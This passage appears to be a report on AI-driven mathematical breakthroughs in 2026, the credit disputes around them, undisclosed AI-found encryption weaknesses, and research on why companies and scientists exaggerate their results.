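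OpenAI described the search in unusual detail. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the prize problems, and they set an unreleased model to work on all the remaining ones. The model ran as many agents at once. The group that solved Navier–Stokes had about 10,000 agents and reached a proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version. Solving the problem took about 130 billion tokens. Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". That is at least a thousand times the price given for Astra's ten results.

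The rumour was about Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. They had worked together for about a year, outside their jobs, on a similar breakdown in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. They used models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and had a Lean-checked proof by 22 August. They published it late on 7 September, about twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster released a statement explaining why they had hurried, and apologised for the Euler paper, which he said "can only be described as AI slop".

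According to Buckmaster, OpenAI staff told him on 6 September that their model had a proof for Navier–Stokes with a force. He became suspicious, because he and Alpöge had quietly chosen that approach and he knew of almost nobody else pursuing it. He asked whether the model had trained on the drafts he and Alpöge had put into Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and says he got no answer. He also says that Bubeck wanted Alpöge taken off the list of authors because he worked at Anthropic, and that when Buckmaster threatened to go public, the reply was "Why would you ruin your career?" Buckmaster added that he had not seen OpenAI's proof, did not know whether it had used their data and was not accusing anyone.

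OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before publication, and that nobody had accessed their user data to solve the problem. It conceded that de-identified data from their use of its products might have helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the two approaches appeared different. The company said it had offered to release the results together and to recognise the pair's priority.

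Buckmaster says OpenAI first claimed that its model had needed very little human input, which he found to be untrue. OpenAI's own account supports him. The agents produced the proof, but OpenAI's staff chose the problems and gave different versions of them to different groups of agents. When the agents unexpectedly solved a version of the Euler problem without a force, the staff moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. The staff also used Codex to combine the best ideas from separate groups.

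Buckmaster's suspicion about the force is harder to confirm. Statements C and D are part of the official description, OpenAI says that it assigned them to separate groups of agents, and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet. The underlying method was already public. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had shown by 2023 that an infinite series of smooth layers could make a version of the Euler equations break down, although the force in their solution was too irregular for the prize. The agents could have arrived at the same approach without seeing any private drafts. Only OpenAI's training records could show whether the drafts also played a part, and outsiders can't inspect those records. Outsiders also have only the two sides' conflicting accounts of the conversations of 6 September.

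The rumour helped OpenAI. Knowing that someone else has probably solved a problem justifies spending millions of dollars on an attempt that would otherwise look hopeless. Altman said that OpenAI had heard Anthropic's models might have solved a major problem and wondered whether its own models could do the same.

Quanta Magazine reported that both teams had relied heavily on earlier work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, a debt that is clearer than the disputed one. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official description of the problem, called them the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster said that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. The main text of OpenAI's announcement named neither of them. OpenAI said that it did not intend to claim the $1 million.

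### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October both companies solved the same problem within days of each other. In 3-SAT, the task is to choose true or false for each of n variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps. Better methods had reduced this to 2^(cn) with ever smaller values of c, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis was that c could not fall below some positive limit. On 26 October OpenAI released a method whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, and a Lean proof.

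Such a method can still be far too slow to use in practice. If it takes 2^(n/log₂ n) steps, a problem with 1,000 variables would need about 10³⁰. The consequences were mainly theoretical, because many results showing that other problems are hard had assumed the hypothesis or its "strong" version, and both are now known to be false. One such result, in a paper that OpenAI had listed in August among five following from the unit distance result, was that finding the two points furthest apart in a high-dimensional set takes quadratic time if the strong version holds. The reasoning is still valid, but it no longer supports the conclusion that the task is slow. Whether P equals NP, the more famous question about which problems computers can solve quickly, remains open.

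Lance Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, described how researchers posted simpler proofs within days, which is good evidence that people could understand the idea as well as check it. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and said that an internal Claude model had found the main algorithm on 16 October with no human input. OpenAI has priority under the usual rule, which credits whoever publishes first, since the earlier date comes from Anthropic's own records. Still, two successes by different companies' models are stronger evidence of ability than one.

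### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann's hypothesis of 1859 is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. It concerns the zeta function, which for large enough s is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and which mathematicians can extend to almost all complex numbers. Riemann proposed that, apart from a simple family at the negative even numbers, every value of s at which the function equals zero has a real part of exactly ½. If so, the standard estimate of the number of primes below x is never wrong by much more than the square root of x. Below a trillion, for instance, there are about 37.6 billion primes, and the estimate is off by about 38,000.

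In August 2026 a member of Anthropic's staff asked an unreleased version of Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that the attempt failed but led to an advance on a related problem. Mathematicians had previously shown that at least 41.6 per cent of the non-trivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function obey the hypothesis, and Claude raised this lower bound to 67.2 per cent. Scientific American published an article headlined *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, although Anthropic had not claimed that it did. The article said that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago".

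That was a reasonable judgement of the August result, since a proof about two-thirds of the zeros does not lead in any obvious way to a proof about all of them. But it was a poor guide to how soon a full proof would come. By 19 October AI had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which rules out zeros in a strip near the edge of the region where they could lie. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had worked through the argument, which they had not done for other recent AI proofs, and that one mathematician called the implications "staggering". On 20 November, just over three months after the failed attempt, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the full hypothesis.

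He released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code with no paper to explain it, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The next day the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintain Lean and its main mathematical library, endorsed the statement and the proof. Their joint announcement, quoted in Faisal's *Mathematicians Certify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof* (2026), expressed "full confidence". Five days after the release, Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) noted that the proof still had no complete explanation for human readers and that the Clay Institute had not recognised it.

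Faisal's headline credits the Riemann proof to Claude, while the joint announcement credits it to Alpöge. Alpöge says he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Epoch AI counts a problem as "solved by AI" only if the AI unambiguously contributed the core ideas. It refused to count one problem after the people who solved it said it would be practically impossible to draw a sharp line between their reasoning and the machine's. The Riemann proof would also be hard to classify under that rule, although nobody disputes that it is correct.

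### Checking a material instead of a proof

Scientists in other fields can't usually check a claim in a day. In November 2023 Szymanski and colleagues reported in Nature that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in California guided by AI, had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Chemists raised doubts online within days, but testing the claim properly meant reanalysing the X-ray measurements of each powder. More than three months after the original paper, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) published a critique in a journal, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, which concluded that none of the materials was new. They argued that the software had often mistaken a known compound, in which different atoms share the same positions at random, for a new, ordered one. The A-Lab team accepted that a person could have analysed the measurements better, but maintained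 that the laboratory had worked. No program could settle the dispute, because crystallographers have to judge how well a proposed structure fits the data.

### The Leiden Declaration and its later tests

Mathematicians had anticipated some of these disputes. In June 2026 Alper, Barany and colleagues (2026) published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. According to The Next Web's *The world’s mathematicians just issued a formal declaration*, it had 37 verified signatories on its first day. It later had more than 2,600. The working group warned that AI produces plausible arguments that may be wrong, that models fail to cite the work they draw on, and that companies publicise results before other mathematicians can evaluate them. One example of early publicity was Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which solved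 three problems from a mathematics competition in 2024. Scientific American reports that its methods took more than a year to appear in a peer-reviewed journal.

The warning about citations proved accurate within two months, when specialists examined Astra's results. The warning about haste also held up. Buckmaster and Alpöge feared that a company would publish first, so they released a paper they were ashamed of, and the Riemann proof had no paper at all. The concern about wrong arguments has mattered less for the major results, since Lean checked most of them. It still applies to the many ordinary papers that people now write with AI and do not check in Lean.

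Under the heading "Don't believe the hype", the working group told governments that technology companies have a strong commercial incentive to overstate what their products can do. That is true, and the advice to consult mathematicians instead of relying on press releases was sensible. But an incentive to exaggerate does not make a particular claim false. A minister who took the heading as a forecast would have been badly unprepared for the next six months, though the group made no forecast and stated that the document reflected the technology as of May.

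OpenAI and the working group disagree in principle about authorship. The Declaration reserves credit and responsibility for people, on the grounds that every result depends on human labour, even where AI obscures it. When OpenAI announced Astra's results, it replied that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent how the proof came about. Both positions can be held honestly. A paper could name the model as the source of an argument and a person as responsible for it, and OpenAI did accept responsibility for correctness. Under the Declaration, that responsibility also covers complete citations, and OpenAI's were incomplete.

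Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields medalists published a declaration, which Tao (2026), one of the 25, announced online. According to *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet 第一财经, they argued that a solved problem is valuable mainly as a sign that people have understood something new. If companies pursue solutions as fast as possible to advertise their models, the number of solved problems can rise without much gain in understanding. The medalists did not deny that AI was solving important problems.

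Later results support this to different degrees. Researchers quickly simplified the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and the unit distance proof gave them a technique to use on other problems. The Riemann proof fits the medallists' worry better for now, because mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true but most cannot yet explain why.

### Gebru and Bender's essay

On 22 September MIT Technology Review published *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype*, by Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, two long-standing critics of the AI industry. In the Japanese edition, *主張：「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな* (Gebru and Bender, 2026), they ask whether the summer's announcements were world-changing breakthroughs or just marketing. They say that experts who examined the claims found the mathematical results less new than they had seemed. They also argue that phrases such as "rogue model" make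 software sound powerful while shifting blame away from the company that built it, and that the public should listen to independent experts.

The first point is fair to the complaints about Astra, and Navier–Stokes also owed a lot to earlier human work. But a result can be both a breakthrough and marketing. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on Navier–Stokes partly to show what its new model could do, and the proof is correct. Within two months of the essay, AI had also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. It would have been wrong to conclude from the missing citations that the models could not do important mathematics. The point about blame does not depend on how capable the models are, and if anything it matters more when they can do more.

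### What the results show about general ability

A list of famous successes is a biased sample, because companies choose which results to announce. An analyst who writes as djbinder tried to correct for this in December with *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), posted on the forum LessWrong. Djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that people or machines had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a whole year was four.

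How often a problem is mentioned is only a rough measure of its importance, and some problems may be famous mainly for their memorable names. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic chose the list, and the increase is large enough that it would remain even if a good many problems were added or removed.

Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The headlines can give the impression that AI is good mainly at finding counterexamples, because it disproved the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures, showed that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can break down, and refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

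It is less clear whether this ability carries over to other kinds of work. The Leiden working group explained that companies favor mathematics because software can check formal proofs automatically, which gives a model almost unlimited practice with reliable feedback. The companies often assume that skill at proving theorems will extend to reasoning in general. Nearly all these results are in mathematics or theoretical computer science, so they cannot be used to test that assumption. People who run hospitals or draft laws have no equivalent of Lean to check their decisions, and the models that produced these results still sometimes misread simple pictures.

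Even within mathematics, AI's success depends heavily on the effort behind it. On a small budget, GPT-6 Astra settled only two of Epoch's 68 Erdős conjectures. The Navier–Stokes proof took a stronger model, about 10,000 agents and a team of researchers who could move the agents to whichever problem looked most promising. Both results reflect what AI could do in the autumn of 2026, but the first is a better guide to what a company can expect from a model it can buy, and the second to what a leading laboratory can do when it is willing to spend millions of dollars on one question.

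## The encryption weaknesses announced without their evidence

The AI companies published proofs of their main mathematical results, so outsiders could argue about credit without taking the mathematics on trust. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had each found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not say which kinds were flawed or how they had found the weaknesses, so hardly anyone could check the claims. Publishing the evidence might have helped criminals and foreign spies, but a company with no evidence could give the same reason for secrecy.

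### From rumour to joint statement

On 23 November both companies released proofs of a conjecture known as VP≠VNP. Aaronson (2026) explained in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that theorists had treated it since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P versus NP, a problem with large implications for encryption. Rumours soon spread that AI models were close to solving P versus NP too. According to The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts*, the clues included vague social media posts by the companies' staff and claims by researchers to have seen the findings. By the end of the month newspapers were reporting, mostly citing anonymous experts, that the companies had unpublished results showing weaknesses in encryption. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Cryptography researchers form new group amid rising speculation about AI's ability* that cryptographers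 had set up a group to review such claims.

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the mathematics behind post-quantum encryption, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. Its model had found a theoretical attack that would need an impossibly large quantum computer. Anthropic said the work had no practical consequences for today's security systems.

The next day the technology writer Karl Bode dismissed the whole episode as hype in *Quantum Computing Encryption Circle Jerk* (2026). He wrote that weeks of alarming stories had ended in thought exercises about computers that would never exist, and that AI companies were exploiting a careless press to justify their valuations. He was right that the papers threatened nobody and that many headlines had obscured this, but he assumed that the rumours had been about these papers.

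On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the US government's own, told operators of the country's most sensitive networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. It said that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. It wrote that these discoveries, together with the older worry about quantum computers, posed "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA and two other US agencies said in a separate statement that day that the disclosures did not present "an immediate and widespread threat".

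*Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), from The Rupture Brief, reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. They may be compatible. The NSA also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later, so a weakness that nobody can exploit this year could still expose information that must stay secret for twenty years.

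Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the NSA's call the same day. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, another of the eight, wrote in a post that the company had received a briefing and that the matter was "a big deal" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers, but he would not name the algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

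Two days later Anthropic (2026) published its joint statement with OpenAI. The companies confirmed that the government's warning referred to flaws their researchers had found separately in recent months while testing unreleased models. They wrote that the flaws lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, but do not affect the American post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public. They named no algorithm, and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

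On 6 December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the companies had been talking to the government since the summer. They had not cracked encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government had asked them to pause the work, and VandeHei could not establish whether all of them had. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the NSA had already shut down the laboratories' cryptography research and wanted a first look at any future findings.

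According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged during the week, while shares in cybersecurity companies soared. Bitcoin briefly rose on 5 December, from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700, but lost the gain by mid-afternoon. Its owners authorise payments with elliptic-curve cryptography, and the companies did not say whether the weaknesses affect it. The owners of four wallets inactive since Bitcoin's first year moved their coins to newer, more secure addresses within hours of the US warning. The price reflects how worried traders were, but it is not evidence of how serious the flaws are, because almost all traders knew as little about the flaws as anyone else.

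### Confirmation by people who have seen the work

Outsiders who cannot examine a proof have to look for events that would be unlikely if the claim were false. The clearest one here is Whitehouse's statement that the discovery itself was valid, because his agency would be badly embarrassed if it wasn't. DARPA's experts also saw confidential results, but they decided only that Microsoft's plan for a quantum computer was worth pursuing.

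However, the NSA had told the NCSC about the discovery through classified channels, and Whitehouse referred questions about who had made it back to the Americans. His statement adds much more if British cryptographers checked the mathematics themselves, but it is unclear whether they did. To illustrate with invented numbers, if an outsider gives such a claim a 25 per cent chance of being true, the odds are 1 to 3. If the NSA is nine times as likely to endorse a true claim as a false one, its endorsement raises the odds to 9 to 3, or 75 per cent. An equally careful, independent check by a second agency would raise them to 27 to 1, or about 96 per cent. If the second agency only repeats what the NSA told it, the chance stays at 75 per cent. The same reasoning applies to the eight technology companies, which endorsed the advice to switch but did not vouch for the findings.

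Soghoian writes that many cryptographers distrust the NSA, and asks whether it already knew about the weaknesses. But suspecting the agency of hiding flaws gives little reason to think it would invent them. An agency that reads other countries' messages gives up some of that access when it urges everyone to replace weak encryption, which makes its warning more credible.

Anthropic and OpenAI are rivals, so their agreement is also some evidence for their claims. It would be stronger evidence if they had said whether they found the same weakness.

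Nobody has yet done an independent check whose reasoning outsiders can read. NIST, the agency that sets American civilian encryption standards, issued a short statement on 3 December that did not appear to address the private disclosures. Academic cryptographers have been mostly silent, and Soghoian understands that those who know the details have had to promise secrecy. There is therefore fairly good evidence that some weakness exists, but little to show how bad it is. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thinks people are reading too much into the official warnings and calls the matter a strategic priority rather than an emergency.

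The decision to adopt post-quantum encryption doesn't depend much on the answer. Governments had already told organisations to adopt it because of the threat from quantum computers, and the NCSC has kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the most important systems. About 70 per cent of British internet traffic already has this protection. The secrecy matters more to an organisation deciding how much disruption to accept to finish sooner.

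### Costly action

Anthropic and OpenAI said they would finish moving their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Replacing encryption throughout a large company is expensive, and Soghoian warns that rushing it costs more and can take down important systems. A company that had made up the weaknesses would be spending that money to protect itself against something it knew didn't exist.

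The extra cost is smaller than it appears, because both companies would have had to switch eventually. So far they have also only promised to switch. By the middle of 2027 outsiders will be able to check part of that promise, since anyone who connects to a company's public servers can see which kinds of encryption they offer. The internal systems will be harder to inspect. Even if both companies keep to the schedule, that would show only that they believed their findings. They could be sincerely mistaken, as the Delft physicists were in 2018.

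Pausing research would hurt an AI company more than upgrading its servers, because rivals might get ahead. But if the NSA imposed the pause, it is evidence of what the NSA believed. Anthropic had only just listed its shares, which Bode takes as a motive to exaggerate. The listing also gave the company a reason to be careful, because a listed company that invents a discovery can face the same kind of securities case as Presto did.

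### A sealed commitment

The companies could easily have offered another form of evidence. A hash function is a program that turns any document into a short string of characters, called a hash. The same document always gives the same hash, but nobody knows a practical way to recover a document from its hash or to find a different document with the same hash. A company can write up its discovery, publish only the hash, and release the document years later, when everyone has repaired their systems. Anyone can then recompute the hash and confirm that the company had that exact document when it published the hash.

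The days before Anthropic's lattice papers provided a lesson in how to do this badly. Charles Hoskinson, one of the cryptographers Anthropic had briefed, posted a hash of the main paper's title to prove later that he had known it. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, recounts how Michael DeBono used AI models to guess plausible titles until one produced the same hash. A title has only so many likely wordings, and a computer can test millions of them in seconds. The usual remedy is to add a long random number before hashing and keep it secret until the document comes out:

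published string = hash(document + random number)

With a random number of 128 binary digits, a guesser who already had the right title would still face about 3 × 10³⁸ possibilities.

Publishing a single hash alongside the claim would have prevented Anthropic and OpenAI from quietly changing their account of what they had found. A hash proves when somebody had a document, but not that its contents are correct, and a company can mislead by publishing a hundred hashes of conflicting predictions and later revealing only the prediction that came true. Anthropic knew the method, having published hashes in April for some software flaws that were still awaiting repair, but the statement of 5 December included no hash. A hash would have revealed nothing useful to an attacker, so safety does not explain the omission, although the companies had agreed with the government on what to disclose.

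### The seed numbers

Less than two months earlier, Anthropic had announced a cryptographic discovery that outsiders could check completely. Some widely used elliptic-curve standards depend on long numbers called seeds, which the NSA supplied without explanation for a standard adopted in 2000. Some people suspected the NSA had chosen seeds that gave it a backdoor, or secret way in. Others had spent years trying to recreate the seeds from a joke phrase, because an NSA employee remembered that they came from one.

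Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, published on 16 October, reported that an internal Claude model had found the answer in under half an hour. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock. This makes a backdoor much less plausible, because someone who takes whatever the generator produces is not picking seeds for a hidden weakness. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier. He reproduced the result and declared the bounty claimed.

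He did not need to trust Anthropic or understand how the model had reasoned. Each seed is 160 bits long, so a wrong explanation would produce the right seed by luck about once in 10⁴⁸ tries. Testing a billion clock settings would still leave almost no chance of a false match.

Other discoveries are harder to check even when a company publishes them. In July, Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and a faster way to attack a cut-down version of AES, a very common cipher. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), by the cryptographer Matthew Green, explained that the HAWK attack is extremely easy to check, because anyone can run the code on a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the keys in a few hours. The improvement on AES is too subtle for a test like that.

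This record is a reason to take the December claim more seriously than the same claim from a company that had never published its work. But the record is limited evidence, because the earlier results were safe to publish and outsiders could have caught any mistakes in them.

### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay for criticism that adds to hype by accepting a company's boasts about its product and turning them into fears. A critic who warns that an app can control people's minds, for instance, repeats the best claim an advertising salesman could make for it. The word now also covers warnings from the companies themselves. In September OpenAI said that Astra had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability and that only trusted testers would get its most powerful features at first. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic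 courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both trying to reassure governments about risk while persuading investors to buy their shares; a warning about how dangerous a model is can help somewhat with both.

Anthropic's launch of Claude Mythos Preview in April is a good test of the idea. The company said the model could find and exploit flaws in a very wide range of software without human help, and was therefore too risky to release to everyone. This warning made the model sound as capable as almost any advertisement could have. Most of the flaws had not yet been fixed, so Anthropic kept the details secret, much as it did in December.

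Outsiders had more evidence in April, however. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos and found it clearly better than earlier models at attacks that take many steps, though the tests used practice networks that nobody was defending. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used it to find many real flaws and fixed them. Other researchers found that much cheaper models could spot some of the same flaws if someone first pointed them to the right piece of code, so Mythos's lead in recognising flaws was smaller than the launch implied. Anthropic's warning was good publicity and largely true. The testers did not show that the model could break into a well-defended organisation, and some press coverage went too far in suggesting that it could.

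By August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than a hundred other companies were warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Many of these companies had something to sell, but intelligence agencies, which don't sell AI models, had given a similar timescale in June, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*.

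The November rumours fit Vinsel's word better than the December statement does. Staff dropped hints that made their employers' models sound powerful, and journalists turned these hints, which were too vague even to count as overclaims, into warnings of global chaos. On 5 December the companies made a narrower claim, told the public there was no immediate threat and advised people to follow existing guidance. The announcement still made their models look formidable, but by then Bitcoin's price had already fallen and an American official was assuring reporters that nobody needed to hoard food.

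## Why exaggeration pays

In most of these cases, people had to decide whether to pay before anyone could see the technology work. People bought tokens for networks that did not exist, and DARPA has to judge Microsoft's plan years before there is a useful quantum computer to test. Waiting for proof would be safer, but the money often pays for the work that would provide it, and a funder who waits may lose the best projects to a bolder funder. Funders therefore have to compare promises, and an applicant who promises more has an advantage over an equally good one who promises less. In the token sales that Momtaz studied, founders who exaggerated raised more money in less time.

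### A founder's choice

Suppose a founder expects to gain $4 million from a funding round if she describes her product accurately, and $10 million if she inflates what it can do. The exaggeration is worth an extra $6 million to her. If somebody exposes it, she will lose a fixed sum through fines, legal costs and lost business. She also cares less about distant losses than immediate ones, and divides a loss by 1.2 for each year before it arrives. Exaggerating pays if

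extra gain > chance of exposure × penalty ÷ 1.2ᵗ

where t is the number of years until exposure. With invented figures, her choice looks like this:

| Chance of exposure | Years until exposure | Penalty | Expected cost today | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3 | $15 million | $2.6 million | Exaggerate |
| 30% | 0 | $15 million | $4.5 million | Exaggerate |
| 80% | 3 | $15 million | $6.9 million | Be honest |
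| 80% | 6 | $15 million | $4.0 million | Exaggerate |
| 30% | 3 | $40 million | $6.9 million | Be honest |

A 30 per cent chance of exposure would not deter her, even if exposure came immediately. An 80 per cent chance would, but only if exposure came within about four years. A large penalty can make up for a small chance of getting caught, but if that chance is 30 per cent and exposure takes three years, the penalty has to exceed about $35 million. Few founders have that much to lose, and bankruptcy limits what anyone can collect, so fines alone may not deter the head of a small company. A prison sentence is harder to escape, and Saniger could face one if a court convicts him over Nate.

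A founder can also lower the chance of exposure by making vague promises like those Löffler and colleagues describe. Her engineers may make the claim true before anyone checks. If she sincerely expects them to, she will think exposure very unlikely, so she can exaggerate without feeling dishonest.

Exaggeration is harder to give up once it is common. Suppose funders know that applicants usually double their figures, so they halve whatever they read. If a founder truthfully says that her software handles 40 per cent of orders, funders will assume 20. She has to claim 80 per cent to make them believe 40. Her exaggeration no longer deceives an experienced funder, but she would lose money by being the first to stop.

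### Promotional words in grant applications

*Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science* (Peng, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) counts promotional words such as "unique" and "revolutionary" in 13,520 applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder in Denmark, and 3,210 applications from one American university to two public agencies, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation (NSF). The sample also includes rejected applications, which most earlier researchers did not have. A typical application contained about one promotional word in every hundred.

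The Danish foundation funded 16.8 per cent of its applications. Peng and colleagues estimated that the chance of funding rose from 11 per cent for applications with almost no promotional words to 21 per cent for those with about twice the usual share. They controlled for factors including the applicants' age, gender, citations and previous grants. The American applications showed a similar pattern.

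This is a correlation, and it concerns promotional words rather than exaggeration. The list of 139 words includes "careful", "detailed", "reproducible" and "systematic", which can accurately describe a good plan, and reviewers may have rewarded the plan itself. Applications with more promotional words also tended to combine earlier research in more unusual ways, so some applicants probably deserved words like "novel". But this measure of novelty had no significant link with funding, so it doesn't explain why those applications did better.

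Peng and colleagues also had a computer replace promotional words with neutral ones, such as "revolutionary" with "different". When it replaced all of them, a program trained to judge the tone of scientific writing rated 88 per cent of the NSF applications and 92 per cent of the NIH ones as less positive. Their experiment, as they call it, tests only how the program responds to positive words, because no reviewer read the altered applications. To find out whether the words win grants, someone would have to randomly assign reviewers different versions of the same application.

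Applicants use these words more than they used to. In *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts*, the source of the list, Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022) examined summaries of 901,717 projects that the NIH and related agencies funded between 1985 and 2020. The share containing at least one of the words rose from 72 to 97 per cent. "Novel" gained the most, while "major" and "important" became less common. The researchers decided which words were promotional by reading how applicants used them in 2020, so they may have missed promotional words that applicants used in 1985 and later dropped. They also had no rejected applications for comparison, so they could not test whether the words helped applicants win funding.

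The NIH may have encouraged some of this, because it tells reviewers to score each project's "significance" and "innovation". An applicant who calls a project innovative is partly responding to those criteria. Counts from after 2022 will be harder to interpret because applicants can now write with ChatGPT and similar tools, which overuse certain words. In *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, Naser (2026) looks for this effect in 221,425 funded grants and notes that researchers have already measured it in journal abstracts and peer reviews.

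### Press releases and news coverage

Universities want news coverage partly because it can impress the people who fund them. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press*, compared 462 press releases on health research from 20 British universities with the papers they described and with 668 news stories. They counted a press release as exaggerated if it went further than the paper:

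| Type of exaggeration | Press releases with it | Coverage when exaggerated | Coverage when not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger advice to readers | 40% | 59% | 52% |
| Stronger claim of cause, from a correlation | 33% | 57% | 50% |
| Applying animal or laboratory results to people | 36% | 50% | 43% |

Journalists usually followed the press release. When it exaggerated a causal claim, 81 per cent of the news stories did too, compared with 18 per cent when it did not. But exaggerated press releases got little extra coverage, and none of the differences in coverage was statistically significant.

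A small benefit is still possible, since all three differences favour exaggeration. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the study with press releases from 2014 and 2015 and found differences of 12, 1 and 9 percentage points, again too small to be significant in a sample of that size. It also cites a Dutch study in which exaggerated press releases were 1.5 times as likely to make the news. These studies are all observational, so they cannot show how much coverage the same press release would have received with different wording.

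A randomised trial can show whether exaggeration increases news coverage, and Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, ran one with 312 press releases from nine British press offices. For a randomly chosen group of 144, they suggested claims that matched the strength of the evidence. Journalists covered 55 per cent of that group and 55 per cent of the others. However, many press releases were already suitably cautious, and the press offices could reject the suggestions. The offices made the suggested change in only 35 of the 144, so the trial could easily have missed a modest effect.

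Together, the studies suggest that press officers lose little coverage by being accurate. Those who exaggerate to get into the news may overestimate how much it helps.

### What quantum physicists say about their own hype

Twenty-four quantum physicists discussed their own exaggerations in five online groups in late 2022 (Soto-Sanfiel, Chong and Latorre, 2023, *Hype in Science Communication*). Most said they had deliberately put some hype into their papers, and most gave funding as a reason scientists do it. One said that a professor who wants a grant "has to jump on the hype train". Another said that physicists are much more pessimistic about the field among themselves than with outsiders.

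Some physicists described methods that would suit the founder in the example. One explained that a researcher who expects a result in ten years may promise it for next year, then ask for another year when that one ends, which keeps delaying exposure. Another had failed to tone down his organisation's publicity. He now accepted hyped articles but checked their wording so closely that they contained "not a single false sentence". Such articles can raise expectations too far without making any overclaim that a critic could expose. A third physicist refused to let the marketing team exaggerate his group's result, and the team never published the press release.

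The physicists feared that policymakers would cut funding when the promised results failed to appear. They also worried that exaggeration would drive good scientists away from their institutions, reduce public trust and draw money away from less fashionable research. The senior physicists strongly condemned hype, while the younger ones disapproved of its excesses but tended to accept it as part of the system. This fits their incentives, since losing a grant does less harm to an established career.

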